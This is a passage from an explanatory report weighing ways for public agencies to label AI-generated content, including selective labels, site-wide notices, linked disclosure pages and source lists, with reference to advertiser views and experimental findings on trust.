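| Label only where AI use could mislead | Gives readers information when they most need it | The sender decides what is misleading |

Advertisers favour the last design. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, their trade body, estimates that AI labels cut clicks on advertisements by a third, according to MediaPost's *IAB* (2026). It accepts labels where AI could deceive people, but argues that labelling harmless uses "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers". It has an obvious interest in fewer labels, but its distinction is useful, because an AI-made voice that sounds like the health minister could mislead people in a way that a reviewed table of vaccine dates could not.

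A rule that requires labels on only some messages also changes how readers see the rest. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labelling some AI images slightly raised belief in the images without labels. If people learn that a missing label means nothing is wrong, unlabelled posts from both agencies and fraudsters may gain a little credibility. The rule therefore works best on an agency's own website, where the agency controls every message, and worst on social media.

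It is unclear how much a site-wide notice would reduce the trust an agency loses when its AI use is exposed, though a reporter can hardly accuse an agency of hiding something it has already published. If the notice halved that loss to about 0.26 points, the break-even chance in the first row of the earlier table would rise from 35% to about 70%. The notice would then help the agency even if almost nobody read it, but it would do little for readers who want to know whether AI wrote a particular leaflet.

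An agency could also combine these designs by publishing a site-wide policy, naming the person or office responsible on every page, and reserving a prominent AI label for text that no expert has reviewed and for realistic images or voices. This would match what EU law requires and would tell most readers who checked the advice. It would not satisfy readers who believe that people have a right to know about any use of AI, so the agency could add a short link on each page, such as "How we made this", to a list of what the AI did and who reviewed it. Some participants who preferred a one-line notice in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues suggested something similar, and Meta has replaced its "Made with AI" label with an "AI Info" tag that links to details.

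The page should also list its sources, because a source list offset most of the drop in trust caused by the AI label in Toff and Simon's experiment. A source list is just as useful on a leaflet written without AI.
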